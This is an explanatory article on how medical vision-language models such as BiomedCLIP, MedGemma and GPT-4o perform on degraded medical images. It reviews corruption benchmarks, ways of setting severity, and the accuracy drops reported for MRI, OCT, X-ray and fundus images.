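# Robustness of medical vision-language models to degraded and adversarial images

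## What is a medical vision-language model, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

A medical vision-language model processes a medical image together with text. Given a chest X-ray and a question, it might return a diagnosis, a one-line answer, a box around a suspicious region or a full draft report. Some of these models are trained on medical data, while others are general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, that researchers have tried on scans. Roughly, a model is robust if its output is still correct when the image quality is worse than usual or somebody has tampered with the image.

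Poor images are routine in medicine. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, trace artefacts (distortions from acquiring or processing an image) to patient movement, equipment limits, uneven technician skill and room conditions. An artefact can hide a tumour or produce a pattern that looks like one. Researchers had already measured large drops in performance in older, image-only AI systems, but most of the evidence for vision-language models dates from 2025 and 2026.

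*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sorts medical vision-language models into five architectures. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested all belong to two of these, contrastive and generative.

### Contrastive models

A contrastive model scores how well an image matches each of several texts and picks the best match. The pattern comes from OpenAI's CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. For each batch of N images and their captions, training adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs get similar embeddings and the N² − N wrong pairings get dissimilar ones. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text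 pairs from the internet.

To classify an image, the user writes one short text per label. The model computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding u and each text embedding v, which is u·v / (|u||v|). The similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The model multiplies each similarity by a learned scale factor, which CLIP's developers capped at 100, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. With the scale at 100, each text's probability is p = exp(100s) / Σ exp(100s), where s is the text's similarity and the sum runs over all the texts.

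This example uses three labels, invented numbers and a scale factor of 100. The patient has pneumonia, and the model processes the same X-ray twice, the second time with noise added.

| Text | Similarity, clean | Probability, clean | Similarity, noisy | Probability, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "chest X-ray showing pneumonia" | 0.31 | 87.6% | 0.28 | 25.9% |
| "normal chest X-ray" | 0.29 | 11.8% | 0.29 | 70.5% |
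| "chest X-ray showing pleural effusion" | 0.26 | 0.6% | 0.26 | 3.5% |

A drop of 0.03 in one similarity changed the diagnosis from pneumonia to normal, and the new diagnosis had a fairly high probability. The probabilities add up to 100% over whatever texts the user supplies, so this kind of model assigns a label even to an image of pure static.

The best-known medical version is BiomedCLIP, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained on about 15 million figures and captions from biomedical articles, with a text encoder built for biomedical language. When they gave it an unfamiliar figure and more than 700,000 candidate captions, it ranked the right caption first over 56% of the time. It can also classify images zero-shot, meaning without training examples for the task.

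### Generative models

A generative model writes text in response to an image and a prompt. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a primer on vision-language models, describes a simple design used in the general-purpose model LLaVA. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of feature vectors. A small trained component, the projector, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors, called visual tokens, ahead of the user's prompt and produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

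Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted this design to biomedicine in *LLaVA-Med*, in under 15 hours on eight graphics processors. They first trained only the projector, on 600,000 images with captions. Then they trained the projector and the language model together on conversations about images, which GPT-4 had written from the captions and article text without access to the images. The image encoder stayed fixed throughout, and the language model never receives details that the encoder loses from a noisy scan.

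Even a clean image is heavily compressed before it reaches the language model. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model from Google, gives 21,760 visual tokens for 85 CT slices, or 256 per slice. Each slice enters the encoder at 896 × 896 pixels, so one token represents about 3,100 pixels.

The two families share parts. MedSigLIP, the image encoder in MedGemma, also works alone as a zero-shot classifier that matches images to texts. A weakness in such an encoder can presumably carry over to the generative model built on it, though the language model may reduce or worsen the effect.

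### Tasks and imaging types

Classification assigns an image to one of a fixed set of labels. Visual question answering (VQA) involves answering a question about an image, either by choosing from given options (a closed question) or by writing free text (an open question). BiomedCLIP cannot generate text, so Zhang and colleagues added a trained classifier that chose among answers collected from the training data. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the journal paper on MedGemma, Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) did not compare their model with such results, because choosing from a limited list is easier than answering an open question. Both teams used the two standard VQA datasets, which are small. VQA-RAD has 315 radiology images and SLAKE has 642.

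Visual grounding means marking where a named structure or finding lies in an image. The usual score is intersection over union, the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Models have only recently become competent at this task. On chest X-rays, the first 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 3.1% and version 1.5 scored 38.0%, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*.

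Captioning means writing a short description of an image, and report writing means producing the document that a radiologist would file. Reports are hard to grade. A specially tuned MedGemma scored 30.3 out of 100 on RadGraph F1, which compares the findings in a generated report with those in the original. Yet experts who read MedGemma's reports for Sellergren and colleagues judged that 81% would probably lead to the same clinical decisions as the originals or better ones.

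An X-ray shows the body as a flat shadow. Computed tomography (CT) builds cross-sections from many X-ray measurements, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) builds them from the response of tissue to magnetic fields and radio waves. Ultrasound builds images from the echoes of sound waves. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to image the layers of the retina, while fundus photography takes a colour picture of the back of the eye. Pathology images show tissue under a microscope, and endoscopy sends a camera into the body.

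Each type of image degrades in its own way (small eye movements spoil an OCT scan, for example), and preprocessing alters each one before it reaches the model. CT density, measured in Hounsfield units, spans thousands of values, but MedGemma's encoder accepts only 256 levels per colour channel. MedGemma 1.5 therefore uses the red channel for the range from −1024 to 1024 and the blue channel for the range from 0 to 80, which contains the subtle differences within brain tissue. A noise error of 10 units is 0.5% of the red range but 12.5% of the blue one. The harm an artefact does therefore depends partly on a preprocessing choice that the radiologist never sees.

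### What developers offer these models for

MedGemma is an open model, so anyone can download its weights. Sellergren and colleagues present it as a starting point for developers to train further for their own tasks. They suggest uses such as finding similar past cases, helping radiologists draft reports, linking images with clinical records and matching patients to trials. They recommend it for developers who need a version that will not change, low running costs or the ability to work offline. Otherwise, they acknowledge, larger commercial models may be the better choice.

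They also say benchmark results are only a first step towards showing real-world utility, and ask for validation of safety and reliability in each application. Their overview of evaluation datasets includes medical exams, X-rays, skin photographs, tissue slides and retinal images, but no dataset of deliberately degraded or adversarial images.

The paper describes models that Google first released in 2025, and Google has released newer versions since. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) announced support for CT and MRI volumes in January 2026. Mint's *Google introduces MedGemma 2* (2026) dates the next release to 4 December 2026 and reports that Google requires applications to be clinically validated and overseen by clinicians. Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* emphasizes fetching patient records, calculating clinical scores and citing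 guidelines. In products like these, the image is one of several inputs, and a misread scan could affect later steps.

### Clean accuracy

Robustness is measured against clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, which is often lower than the publicity for these models suggests. Cheng and colleagues drew 200 images for each of three imaging types, half normal and half diseased, so guessing would score 50%. The models reached 64.5% overall on brain MRI, 60.2% on OCT and 60.4% on chest X-rays. BiomedCLIP did best on MRI (77.0%) and X-rays (76.0%), and GPT-4o did best on OCT (77.8%). Meta's Llama 3.2 classified most images as diseased, and MedGemma classified most as normal.

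That last result seems to conflict with the journal paper, where MedGemma beat much larger models on chest X-rays. The two teams used different images, prompts and scores, any of which could explain the gap. Sellergren and colleagues' own table shows a wider gap. MedGemma 4B had an F1 score of 88.9 on one test set from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, and 40.5 on another from the same collection. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found. For the first set, radiologists had settled the labels and the testers left out uncertain cases. In the second, uncertain or missing labels counted as negative. Clean accuracy therefore depends on the test set, labelling rule and prompt as well as the model.

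### What counts as robust

A model is robust to a change in the image if its answer stays correct when the change does not alter the correct answer.

The correct answer has to survive the change, and whether it does depends on the task. Mirror a chest X-ray and a pneumonia is still a pneumonia, but the answer to "which lung?" has switched sides and the grounding box has moved. Cropping can remove the lesion altogether. With enough noise the only right response is that nobody can read the image, which is why Cheng and colleagues separate weak artefacts, which leave an image interpretable, from strong ones, which do not. (How researchers set such severity levels is a subject of its own.)

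A robust model also has to be correct to begin with. A model that calls every scan diseased will never change its answer, but that stability is useless. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) separately measure how often a model's predictions on corrupted images are correct and how often its predictions stay the same after a small change to the image, whether or not they are correct.

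The term "robustness problem" covers three different situations. A corruption is a degradation not intended to mislead the model, such as noise, blur or compression. An adversarial example is an image with a small change computed to make the model answer wrongly. In the third situation, the image is unaltered but differs from the training data because it comes from another hospital, another make of scanner or a kind of patient the data didn't include.

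Unusual images are the hardest of these to study. With a corruption or an attack, researchers have the same scan before and after, so a changed answer must come from the change they made. Scans from an unfamiliar hospital don't come in such pairs. MedGemma 4B scored 48.1 on CheXpert, which its developers had kept out of training, compared with 40.5 on MIMIC-CXR, which they had trained on. The two collections also differ in their patients and labelling rules, so these scores don't show that unfamiliar images are easier. Mehmood and colleagues consider this kind of robustness poorly tested, partly because many influential evaluations rely on chest X-rays from single institutions.

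### Average case and worst case

Corruption robustness is a model's average accuracy on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)], the probability that the model f still gives the correct label y after a corruption c is applied to image x, averaged over corruptions. Adversarial robustness is the lowest accuracy that any change δ smaller than a set limit can cause, written min P(f(x + δ) = y). In practice, an attacker usually computes a separate δ for each image.

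Suppose 1,000 equally strong noise patterns could affect a scan, and the model answers correctly under 990 of them. Its average-case score on that scan is 99%, but its worst-case score is zero because an attacker can choose one of the ten patterns that cause an error.

The gap between the effects of random and adversarial changes widens as images get larger. In a toy model, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, with all weights equal in magnitude. If every value changes by the same tiny amount in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves in proportion to √n, where n is the number of values. If an attacker chooses each direction to do harm, the effects add up and the score moves in proportion to n. An 896 × 896 colour image has about 2.4 million values, so the attacker's change moves the score about 1,550 times as far as a typical random change of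 the same size. Real networks are not weighted sums, but this example shows how a model can tolerate visible noise and still fail on a change too faint to see.

Research on ordinary image classifiers supports this distinction. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier work in which networks withstood random noise but remained open to attack. The two properties are still somewhat related. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against adversarial images made a network noticeably more robust to everyday image changes, even though attackers had already defeated that defence.

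### Where the corruption tests come from

The practice of testing models on a fixed set of corruptions began with everyday photographs. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five severity levels to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition dataset. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression, and the networks being tested were not supposed to have trained on them. The main finding was that error on clean images fell from 43.5% with AlexNet to 23.9% with the later ResNet-50, but the extra error caused by corruptions hardly improved.

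Those figures are now outdated because they describe classifiers with fixed labels, no text input and no medical images. The test design is still useful, and Cheng and colleagues follow it by degrading clean images by algorithm at set strengths and comparing accuracy before and after. Instead of snow, frost and fog, which have no meaning in a CT scan, they use noise, motion, cropping, rotation and the bias field, a gradual change in brightness across the image that is often seen in MRI.

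## How are degraded test images made, and how is their severity set?

These studies made nearly all their degraded images by using a program to alter clean ones, leaving the labels unchanged. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) writes this as I_c = C(I_0; θ), where I_0 is the clean image, C is the kind of corruption and θ sets its strength. Choosing C mostly requires knowing how images degrade in hospitals, but θ is harder to choose because "severe" can mean several things.

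Besides the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, four others cover several imaging types. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) describes an early one, with 12 datasets and corruptions chosen to suit each task and imaging type. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) adds MediMeta-C, which covers cell microscopy, breast imaging, chest X-rays, fundus photographs and OCT. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list of corruptions, with 12 that suit any image and 28 specific to particular imaging types. Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 24,894 question-answer pairs.

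| Benchmark | Imaging types | Kinds of corruption | How severity works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MedMNIST-C* | 9 | 17 | preset levels |
| Cheng and colleagues | 3 | 5 | weak and strong presets |
| Imam and colleagues | 5 | 7 | five preset levels |
| Cui and colleagues | 8 | 40 | five bands of SSIM, a similarity score |
| Liu and colleagues | 7 | 18 | two thresholds set by radiologists |

The 17 in the first row is Liu and colleagues' count. Imam and colleagues count seven corruptions but name eight in their text, including JPEG compression, which has no column in their results.

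### Corruptions that can affect any image

Gaussian noise adds an independent random error to every pixel and imitates thermal noise in the detector's electronics. Impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, turns scattered pixels black or white, as faulty sensor readings do. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor, so it changes bright areas more than dark ones. It resembles the natural grain of an ultrasound image.

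Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which imitates an out-of-focus lens. Motion blur averages along a line, as if the patient or camera had moved during the exposure. Zoom blur averages several enlargements of the same picture.

A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel and imitates over- or under-exposure. A contrast reduction moves the grey values closer together, as a badly chosen display setting would. Gamma correction raises each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power. A power of 2 turns a mid-grey of 0.5 into 0.25 but leaves pure black and pure white unchanged.

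JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each. At low quality, the block edges become visible. Pixelation shrinks the picture and enlarges it again, which removes any detail smaller than the new pixels.

Rotation, shifting, scaling and cropping imitate a badly positioned patient or too small a field of view. Rotation alone loses almost no information, unlike cropping.

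Many of these corruptions come from tests on everyday photographs, and the medical justification for them is sometimes weak. Imam and colleagues attribute brightness shifts partly to changing ambient light, which can spoil a fundus photograph but has no effect on a chest X-ray.

The severity of a corruption also depends on whether it is applied before or after the image is resized. Suppose a study adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 25 grey levels to an X-ray of 2,240 × 2,240 pixels, then shrinks it to the model's input size of 224 × 224. If each block of 10 × 10 pixels is averaged, the noise falls to 25/√100, or 2.5 grey levels. If the study adds the same noise after shrinking, it stays at 25. Two studies with identical noise settings can therefore run very different tests. Imam and colleagues criticise *MedMNIST-C* for its low-resolution images and use larger ones.

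### Artefacts that belong to one imaging type

The bias field in MRI comes from unevenness in the scanner's radio-frequency field. A program simulates it by multiplying the image by a map of smoothly varying values. If the values run from 0.7 on one side of the head to 1.3 on the other, identical tissue looks almost twice as bright on the second side. Ghosting produces faint, displaced copies of the body, usually because breathing or heartbeat moved it rhythmically during the scan.

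Metal implants in CT block most of the X-rays that reach them and leave streaks across the slice. Beam hardening makes the middle of a uniform object look too dark, because the body absorbs low-energy X-rays first and the beam grows more penetrating on its way through. Sparse-view CT takes measurements from fewer angles to reduce the radiation dose, which lowers resolution and adds artefacts. Limited-angle CT omits part of the scanner's arc.

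The remaining types have their own faults:

- **Ultrasound:** A bone or stone reflects the sound and leaves a dark shadow behind it. In reverberation, sound bounces back and forth and draws the same surface several times.
- **OCT:** A blink interrupts the scan, an opaque structure casts a shadow on the layers beneath it, and poor focus softens the whole picture.
- **Pathology:** Laboratories' dyes differ in shade and strength, which Cui and colleagues imitate by shifting hue, saturation and brightness. Liu and colleagues overlay blood cells, dark spots and air bubbles.
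- **Endoscopy and X-ray:** Wet tissue reflects the endoscope's lamp, and bubbles cover the view. X-rays suffer from scattered radiation and from the pattern of the grid that is meant to absorb it.

Researchers disagree about whether a benchmark should include artefacts specific to each modality. Imam and colleagues list modality-specific corruptions among the weaknesses of *MedMNIST-C*, whose developers consider them a strength. Using the same seven corruptions for every modality makes results easier to compare, but it leaves the effects of artefacts such as metal streaks untested. Cui and colleagues argue that generic corruptions miss the faults that matter in each modality.

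A benchmark may include many types of specialised artefact but relatively few examples of them. Liu and colleagues report that 20,588 of their pairs have a degraded image, and about a third of those have an artefact specific to one imaging type. Low resolution accounts for 3,046 pairs, compared with 352 for MRI ghosting. An average over the whole benchmark therefore mostly reflects general corruptions.

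### Simulating the scan or editing the picture

A simulation can corrupt a scanner's raw data and then reconstruct the image, or it can edit the finished image. In CT, the raw data are measurements of how much radiation passes through the body along many paths, which together form a sinogram. In MRI, the raw data are called k-space, a set of measurements that each correspond to a pattern of stripes across the whole image.

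Noise in a low-dose CT scan differs from Gaussian noise added to a finished slice, which gives every pixel an independent error of the same typical size. In a scan, photon counts fluctuate by roughly their square root, so the relative error grows as fewer photons get through the body. If 100,000 photons enter along a path and about 1,800 get through, the fluctuation is about 43, or 2.3%. At a tenth of the dose, only about 180 get through and the fluctuation rises to 7.4%. Along a path where 37% get through, it is only 1.6% at the same low dose. Reconstruction then spreads each error along its whole path, so the noise forms streaks, which are worst where the body is thickest, for example across the shoulders.

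A blur filter cannot reproduce every motion artifact in MRI. For example, if movement disturbs every second line of k-space, a faint copy of the body appears, displaced by half the field of view.

Liu and colleagues simulate low-dose noise and missing CT angles in the sinogram, and accelerated MRI by discarding part of k-space. They make most of their other corruptions by editing the picture directly. Their images come from existing question-and-answer datasets, which generally contain finished pictures, so they presumably calculated each sinogram from a finished slice. This only approximates the scanner's data. A picture saved for display may have lost the original density values, and k-space calculated from a finished MRI lacks details such as the separate signals from each receiving coil. The simulated artefacts should still have roughly the right shape, but "low dose" here does not correspond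 to a known dose.

Cui and colleagues describe each specialised artefact in only a few words, such as "metal-induced streaks" for CT. Judging how realistic the artefacts are requires reading the code, which is public.

### Preset strengths

The simplest way to set severity is to choose the parameters in advance. Cheng and colleagues did this with TorchIO, a library for processing medical images. They applied five artefacts at two strengths to 600 clean images, giving 6,600 images including the originals. The strong versions are supposed to make an image ungradable, meaning nobody could reliably call it normal or diseased.

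That definition fits noise better than rotation. Cheng and colleagues note that rotation changes only the image's orientation, and a doctor could presumably turn the picture back. Strong rotation and strong noise have the same label but may not make an image equally hard to read. The researchers acknowledge that they preset the strengths and suggest that later work measure how far a weakly degraded image differs from the original.

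Imam and colleagues use five severity levels, like ImageNet-C, the 2019 benchmark of corrupted photographs. They apply seven corruptions at each level to five datasets, which produces 175 test sets. They ask developers to use these sets only for testing, because the corruptions would no longer be new to a model trained on them. *MedMNIST-C* offers its corruptions for training as well, so anyone who tests a model on them needs to check the model's training data.

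Preset severity levels make a test easy to repeat, but level 3 blur and level 3 noise are not comparable unless someone has matched them.

### Matching corruptions by SSIM

Cui and colleagues match the severity of different corruptions using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score of how alike two images are. Level 1 covers scores from 0.90 to 0.98, level 2 from 0.80 to 0.89, level 3 from 0.70 to 0.79, level 4 from 0.60 to 0.69 and level 5 from 0.50 to 0.59. To set the strength of each corruption, a binary search tries a value, computes the SSIM and halves the remaining range until the score falls within the level's band.

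In its standard form, SSIM compares the same small window of the clean image x and the degraded image y:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

μ is the mean grey value in the window, σ² is the variance and σ_xy is the covariance between the two versions. The terms with μ compare brightness, and the terms with σ compare contrast and pattern. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers near zero, and are usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for an image with 256 grey levels. Software slides the window, often 11 × 11 pixels, across the picture and averages the scores.

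That average can stay close to 1 even when an edit removes the only sign of disease. In a scan of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, a square lesion of 32 × 32 pixels covers 0.1% of the picture. If the lesion has a grey value of 160 and the tissue around it 120, painting over the lesion with 120 turns a diseased scan into a normal one. A window that lies half on the lesion drops to an SSIM of about 0.13. But only 42 × 42 = 1,764 of the roughly one million windows touch the lesion, and the rest still score 1. Even if all 1,764 scored zero, the average would be 0.998.

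Level 1 starts at 0.98, so completely removing the lesion would not count as even the mildest corruption on this scale. None of these benchmarks removes lesions on purpose, but a dark spot or a bubble could cover a small one, which would change the correct answer but not the label.

SSIM can also exaggerate harmless changes. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels to a perfectly smooth area gives a score of 58.5/(100 + 58.5), or 0.37. The same noise gives a score of 0.90 in a textured area with a standard deviation of 20. An image with a lot of smooth background therefore reaches level 5 with less noise than a textured one. SSIM can also exaggerate a slight rotation, because it compares pixels at the same position and the rotation misaligns them all.

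If an image is darkened but its pattern stays intact, its mean brightness has to fall to about 30% of the original value before SSIM reaches 0.55. Cui and colleagues report that some corruptions never reach level 5 and that the search needs a limit on attempts, and this may be one reason why. The average drop at level 5 may then cover a different mix of corruptions from the average at level 1, which makes any curve through the five levels harder to interpret.

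### Thresholds set by radiologists

Liu and colleagues had three board-certified radiologists set the severity levels. For each kind of corruption, the radiologists viewed a continuous range of strengths and marked the point up to which the diagnostic features remained intact (L1) and the point at which diagnosis became difficult but still possible (L2). The clean image is L0. A program then applied three randomly chosen corruptions to the image in each question-answer pair, each at L1 and at L2.

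A corruption strength that suits most images can still make a particular one unusable, so the three radiologists also reviewed the generated pairs. They discarded a pair if the corruption had destroyed the features needed to answer the question, or if the question could be answered from the text alone. They also removed pairs with a poor-quality original, an artefact that does not occur in that type of imaging, or an L2 image that looked no different from the clean one. In total, they discarded about 8.3% of the pairs.

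This procedure addresses the lesion problem directly, since a radiologist can notice when degradation has removed the relevant finding. It is expensive, and another three radiologists might set the levels differently. But the levels have a clinical meaning that a preset or an SSIM band lacks. If a model answers correctly at L0 and wrongly at L1, it has failed on an image that doctors considered readable.

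### Visible severity and damage to the model

All these scales depend partly on how different a degraded image looks, which may be a poor guide to how much the degradation harms a model's performance. The evidence comes from *VLM-RobustBench*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, which tested 15 vision-language models from five families on 49 kinds of distortion. Some distortions have low, medium and high settings and others are either on or off, making 133 settings in all. The study used two general benchmarks: MMBench, which depends heavily on the image, and MMMU-Pro, which emphasises reasoning.

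Mild spatial changes often lowered accuracy more than dramatic changes in colour or brightness. Glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels to imitate frosted glass, lowered accuracy on MMBench by about 8 percentage points on average even at its lowest setting. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from resampling the image and from geometric distortions such as local stretching. The paper concludes that how severe a change looks is a weak predictor of how difficult it makes the task.

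The sizes of these drops may not carry over to scans, because the images were not medical. However, all 40 models in Liu and colleagues' study had lower overall accuracy at L2 than at L1. Both findings can be true, because more of the same corruption usually does more harm, while a mild case of one corruption can do more harm than a severe case of another.

A preset labeled "weak" looks mild to a person but may still cause a large drop in a model's performance. A weak rotation, for example, could reduce performance more than strong noise. For the same reason, comparing different corruptions at the same numbered level is risky.

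SSIM bands have a similar problem. SSIM does change when pixels are displaced, so some spatial changes may score as more severe than a person would judge them. But two corruptions that both score 0.75 are equally similar to the original only by SSIM's formula, and they may not be equally hard for a model. If Cui and colleagues find that one corruption harms performance more than another at the same level, the difference could come from the model or from how SSIM weights the two changes.

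The radiologists' thresholds are the most defensible because they are meant to establish whether a human can still read the image, not to predict how hard it is for the model. However, one of the discard rules seems unfortunate. The reviewers removed L2 images that looked identical to the clean version, which may have excluded some of the changes that affect models but that people overlook.

### Images that were poor from the start

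Cheng and colleagues also used real photographs of poor quality from the DDR dataset, which contains fundus photographs from 147 hospitals in 23 Chinese provinces. Ophthalmologists graded each photograph from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, or marked it 5 if it was ungradable. Cheng and colleagues counted grades 0 and 1 as normal and grades 2 to 4 as diseased. They selected 100 high-quality and 100 low-quality photographs, each set half normal and half diseased, and 100 ungradable ones.

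These artefacts are real, and several can occur in the same photograph. But as with scans from an unfamiliar hospital, the poor photographs have no clean versions for comparison, so one set may contain harder cases. The sets are also small. If a model's true accuracy were 70% on both, its two scores could easily differ by up to 13 points by chance alone.

DDR labels are also probably least reliable for the worst images, because the ophthalmologists who assigned them presumably looked at the same poor photographs given to the model. Simulated tests avoid this problem by using labels from the clean images.

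### How realistic the simulations are

Imam and colleagues tried to show that their corruptions were realistic by passing clean and corrupted images through a neural network and plotting the resulting features with t-SNE, a method that maps long lists of numbers onto a plane and tries to keep similar items close together. The corrupted images landed in noticeably different places from the clean ones. This shows that the corruptions changed the images, but not that the changes were realistic, because random static would also land away from the clean images.

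Liu and colleagues compared 2,000 simulated degraded images with 2,000 real ones by extracting features with BiomedCLIP and mapping them with t-SNE. Simulated and real images overlapped heavily within each imaging type. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 questions about real degraded images. The ranking hardly changed from that on simulated images, with only a few adjacent models swapping places, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that scores on simulated images reliably indicate how models rank on real ones.

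The result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. Because BiomedCLIP learned from captions, its features may mostly encode that an image is a chest X-ray and barely reflect whether it is noisy. Adding clean images to the map would help test this. If they also overlapped with the other two groups, the overlap would be weak evidence that the artefacts are realistic.

The ranking is stable for a similar reason. The 40 models' accuracies on clean images range from about 43% to 74%, while their drops from L0 to L2 range only from about 3 to 9 points, so a strong model will usually stay ahead of a weak one whether or not the artefacts are realistic. The check therefore supports using the benchmark to rank models, but it does not establish that a model that loses 6 points on simulated images would lose the same amount in a hospital.

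Real artefacts also tend to occur together. A restless patient may be badly positioned and also blur the image. A large patient absorbs more radiation, which increases noise, and scatters more of it, which reduces contrast. Simulated benchmarks generally apply one corruption at a time to an otherwise good image, a limitation that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in their own simulations.

Adding up the performance drops from separate artefacts would not reliably predict their combined effect. Two weak artefacts may together hide a lesion that would be visible with either one alone, or one may partly cancel the other, as when blur smooths out noise. The order also matters, because detector noise comes before JPEG compression in a real image, and the compression changes how the noise looks. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Cui and colleagues' 12 general corruptions alone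 form 66 pairs, and five severity levels for each member of a pair give 1,650 settings, without counting different orders or a third artefact.

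## How far does accuracy fall on degraded images?

In most published tests, vision-language models lose one to ten percentage points of accuracy on degraded medical images. In a few tests, the losses are far larger. One model's accuracy fell by more than half in a question-answering test, and two models that usually located a finding on clean images mostly failed on degraded ones.

The table below gives the main results. An absolute drop is clean accuracy minus degraded accuracy, in percentage points. A relative drop is the absolute drop divided by clean accuracy. The degraded accuracies for Cheng and colleagues are calculated from their published clean accuracies and relative changes. The rows for Liu and colleagues are averages of the 40 separate model results in their appendix.

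| Study | Test | Clean | Degraded | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | Brain MRI, weak artefacts | 64.5% | 62.3% | 2.2 | 3.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues | OCT, weak artefacts | 60.2% | 54.7% | 5.5 | 9.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Chest X-ray, weak artefacts | 60.4% | 54.1% | 6.3 | 10.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Multiple choice, L1 | 61.5% | 60.4% | 1.2 | 1.9% |
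| Liu and colleagues | Multiple choice, L2 | 61.5% | 55.7% | 5.8 | 9.4% |
| Cui and colleagues | VQA, GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 44.0% | 6.0 | 12% |
| Cui and colleagues | VQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.0% | 30.9% | 36.1 | 54% |
| Cui and colleagues | Grounding, MedGemma | 65.4% | 22.3% | 43.1 | 66% |
| Cui and colleagues | Grounding, MedGemma 1.5 | 69.2% | 29.0% | 40.2 | 58% |

The tests differ in task, images and severity, so the rows do not form a ranking.

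### Disease detection with weak artefacts

Cheng and colleagues tested models on the simple task of deciding whether an image was normal or diseased. The diseases were brain tumours on MRI, three diseases of the central retina on OCT, and pneumonia or COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The models were GPT-4o, two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, BiomedCLIP and MedGemma.

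The average drops of about 2, 5 and 6 points look small partly because the models had little accuracy above chance (50%) to lose. On X-rays, their average margin above chance shrank from 10.4 points to about 4. The margin roughly halved on OCT and shrank by about 15% on MRI. This comparison is rough because the researchers counted refusals and complaints about image quality as errors, so a model could score below 50% without misreading any images.

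The largest drop in accuracy highlighted for a simulated artefact came from noise. BiomedCLIP, which had been among the best models on clean chest X-rays, fell from 76.0% to 46.6% accuracy, a relative drop of 38.5%. This was no better than chance, even though the noisy images were supposed to remain interpretable.

Weak noise had a very different effect on MRI. BiomedCLIP's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 80.1%, but its sensitivity, the share of diseased scans it correctly identified, fell from 95.0% to 78.2%. With 100 tumour scans and 100 normal ones, those figures imply that the model missed 5 tumours on the clean scans and about 22 on the noisy ones. Accuracy still rose because false alarms fell from about 41 to 18. A clinic screening for tumours would probably prefer the model's performance on clean scans, despite the lower accuracy.

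Weak artefacts lowered sensitivity on MRI and OCT but raised it on X-rays. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because healthy lungs look dark on X-rays and many lung diseases show up as pale patches, so an artefact that makes the lungs paler could push a model towards answering "diseased". The results for the two Claude versions fit this explanation, since both recognised more of the diseased X-rays but became less accurate overall.

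Some artefacts improved accuracy. Slightly cropping brain scans raised the score of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.9%, a relative gain of 13.3%. The researchers think that cropping removed blank background, so more of the image showed the brain, where tumours are usually large and central. Adding a bias field (uneven brightness) raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.9%, which they suspect is due to the model's safeguards. Some models answered more questions when the images had weak artefacts than when they were clean, and each refusal counted as an error. GPT-4o may therefore have become more willing to answer without getting better at finding tumours.

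Both gains have p-values below 0.001, which seems too low for 200 images. Claude's accuracy rose from about 65% to 74%, and two independent samples of 200 would differ by at least that much by chance about 6% of the time. A test that paired each scan with its cropped version could give stronger evidence. However, the researchers also resampled their results 1,000 times, and if their significance test treated those resamples as independent data, almost any difference would look significant.

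The wording of the prompt could affect accuracy more than the artefact. On X-rays with simulated motion, GPT-4o recognised 80.9% of diseased cases when prompted for only a category, but 33.1% when prompted for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers attribute the decline to more frequent refusals. With step-by-step prompts, MedGemma's conclusion contradicted its reasoning on 20.4% of clean X-rays and 42.7% of those with weak motion, so a doctor reading the explanation could reach the opposite diagnosis from the model's.

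Most models were also less accurate on poor-quality real fundus photographs than on good ones. GPT-4o scored highest on the good photographs (73.1%) and Llama 3.2 lowest (47.0%). MedGemma had the largest drop on the poor ones, 41% in relative terms. Its score on the good photographs was between those of the other two models, so it lost between 19 and 30 percentage points. A drop that large is probably not due to chance alone, even with such small sets, though the poor photographs may also be harder cases.

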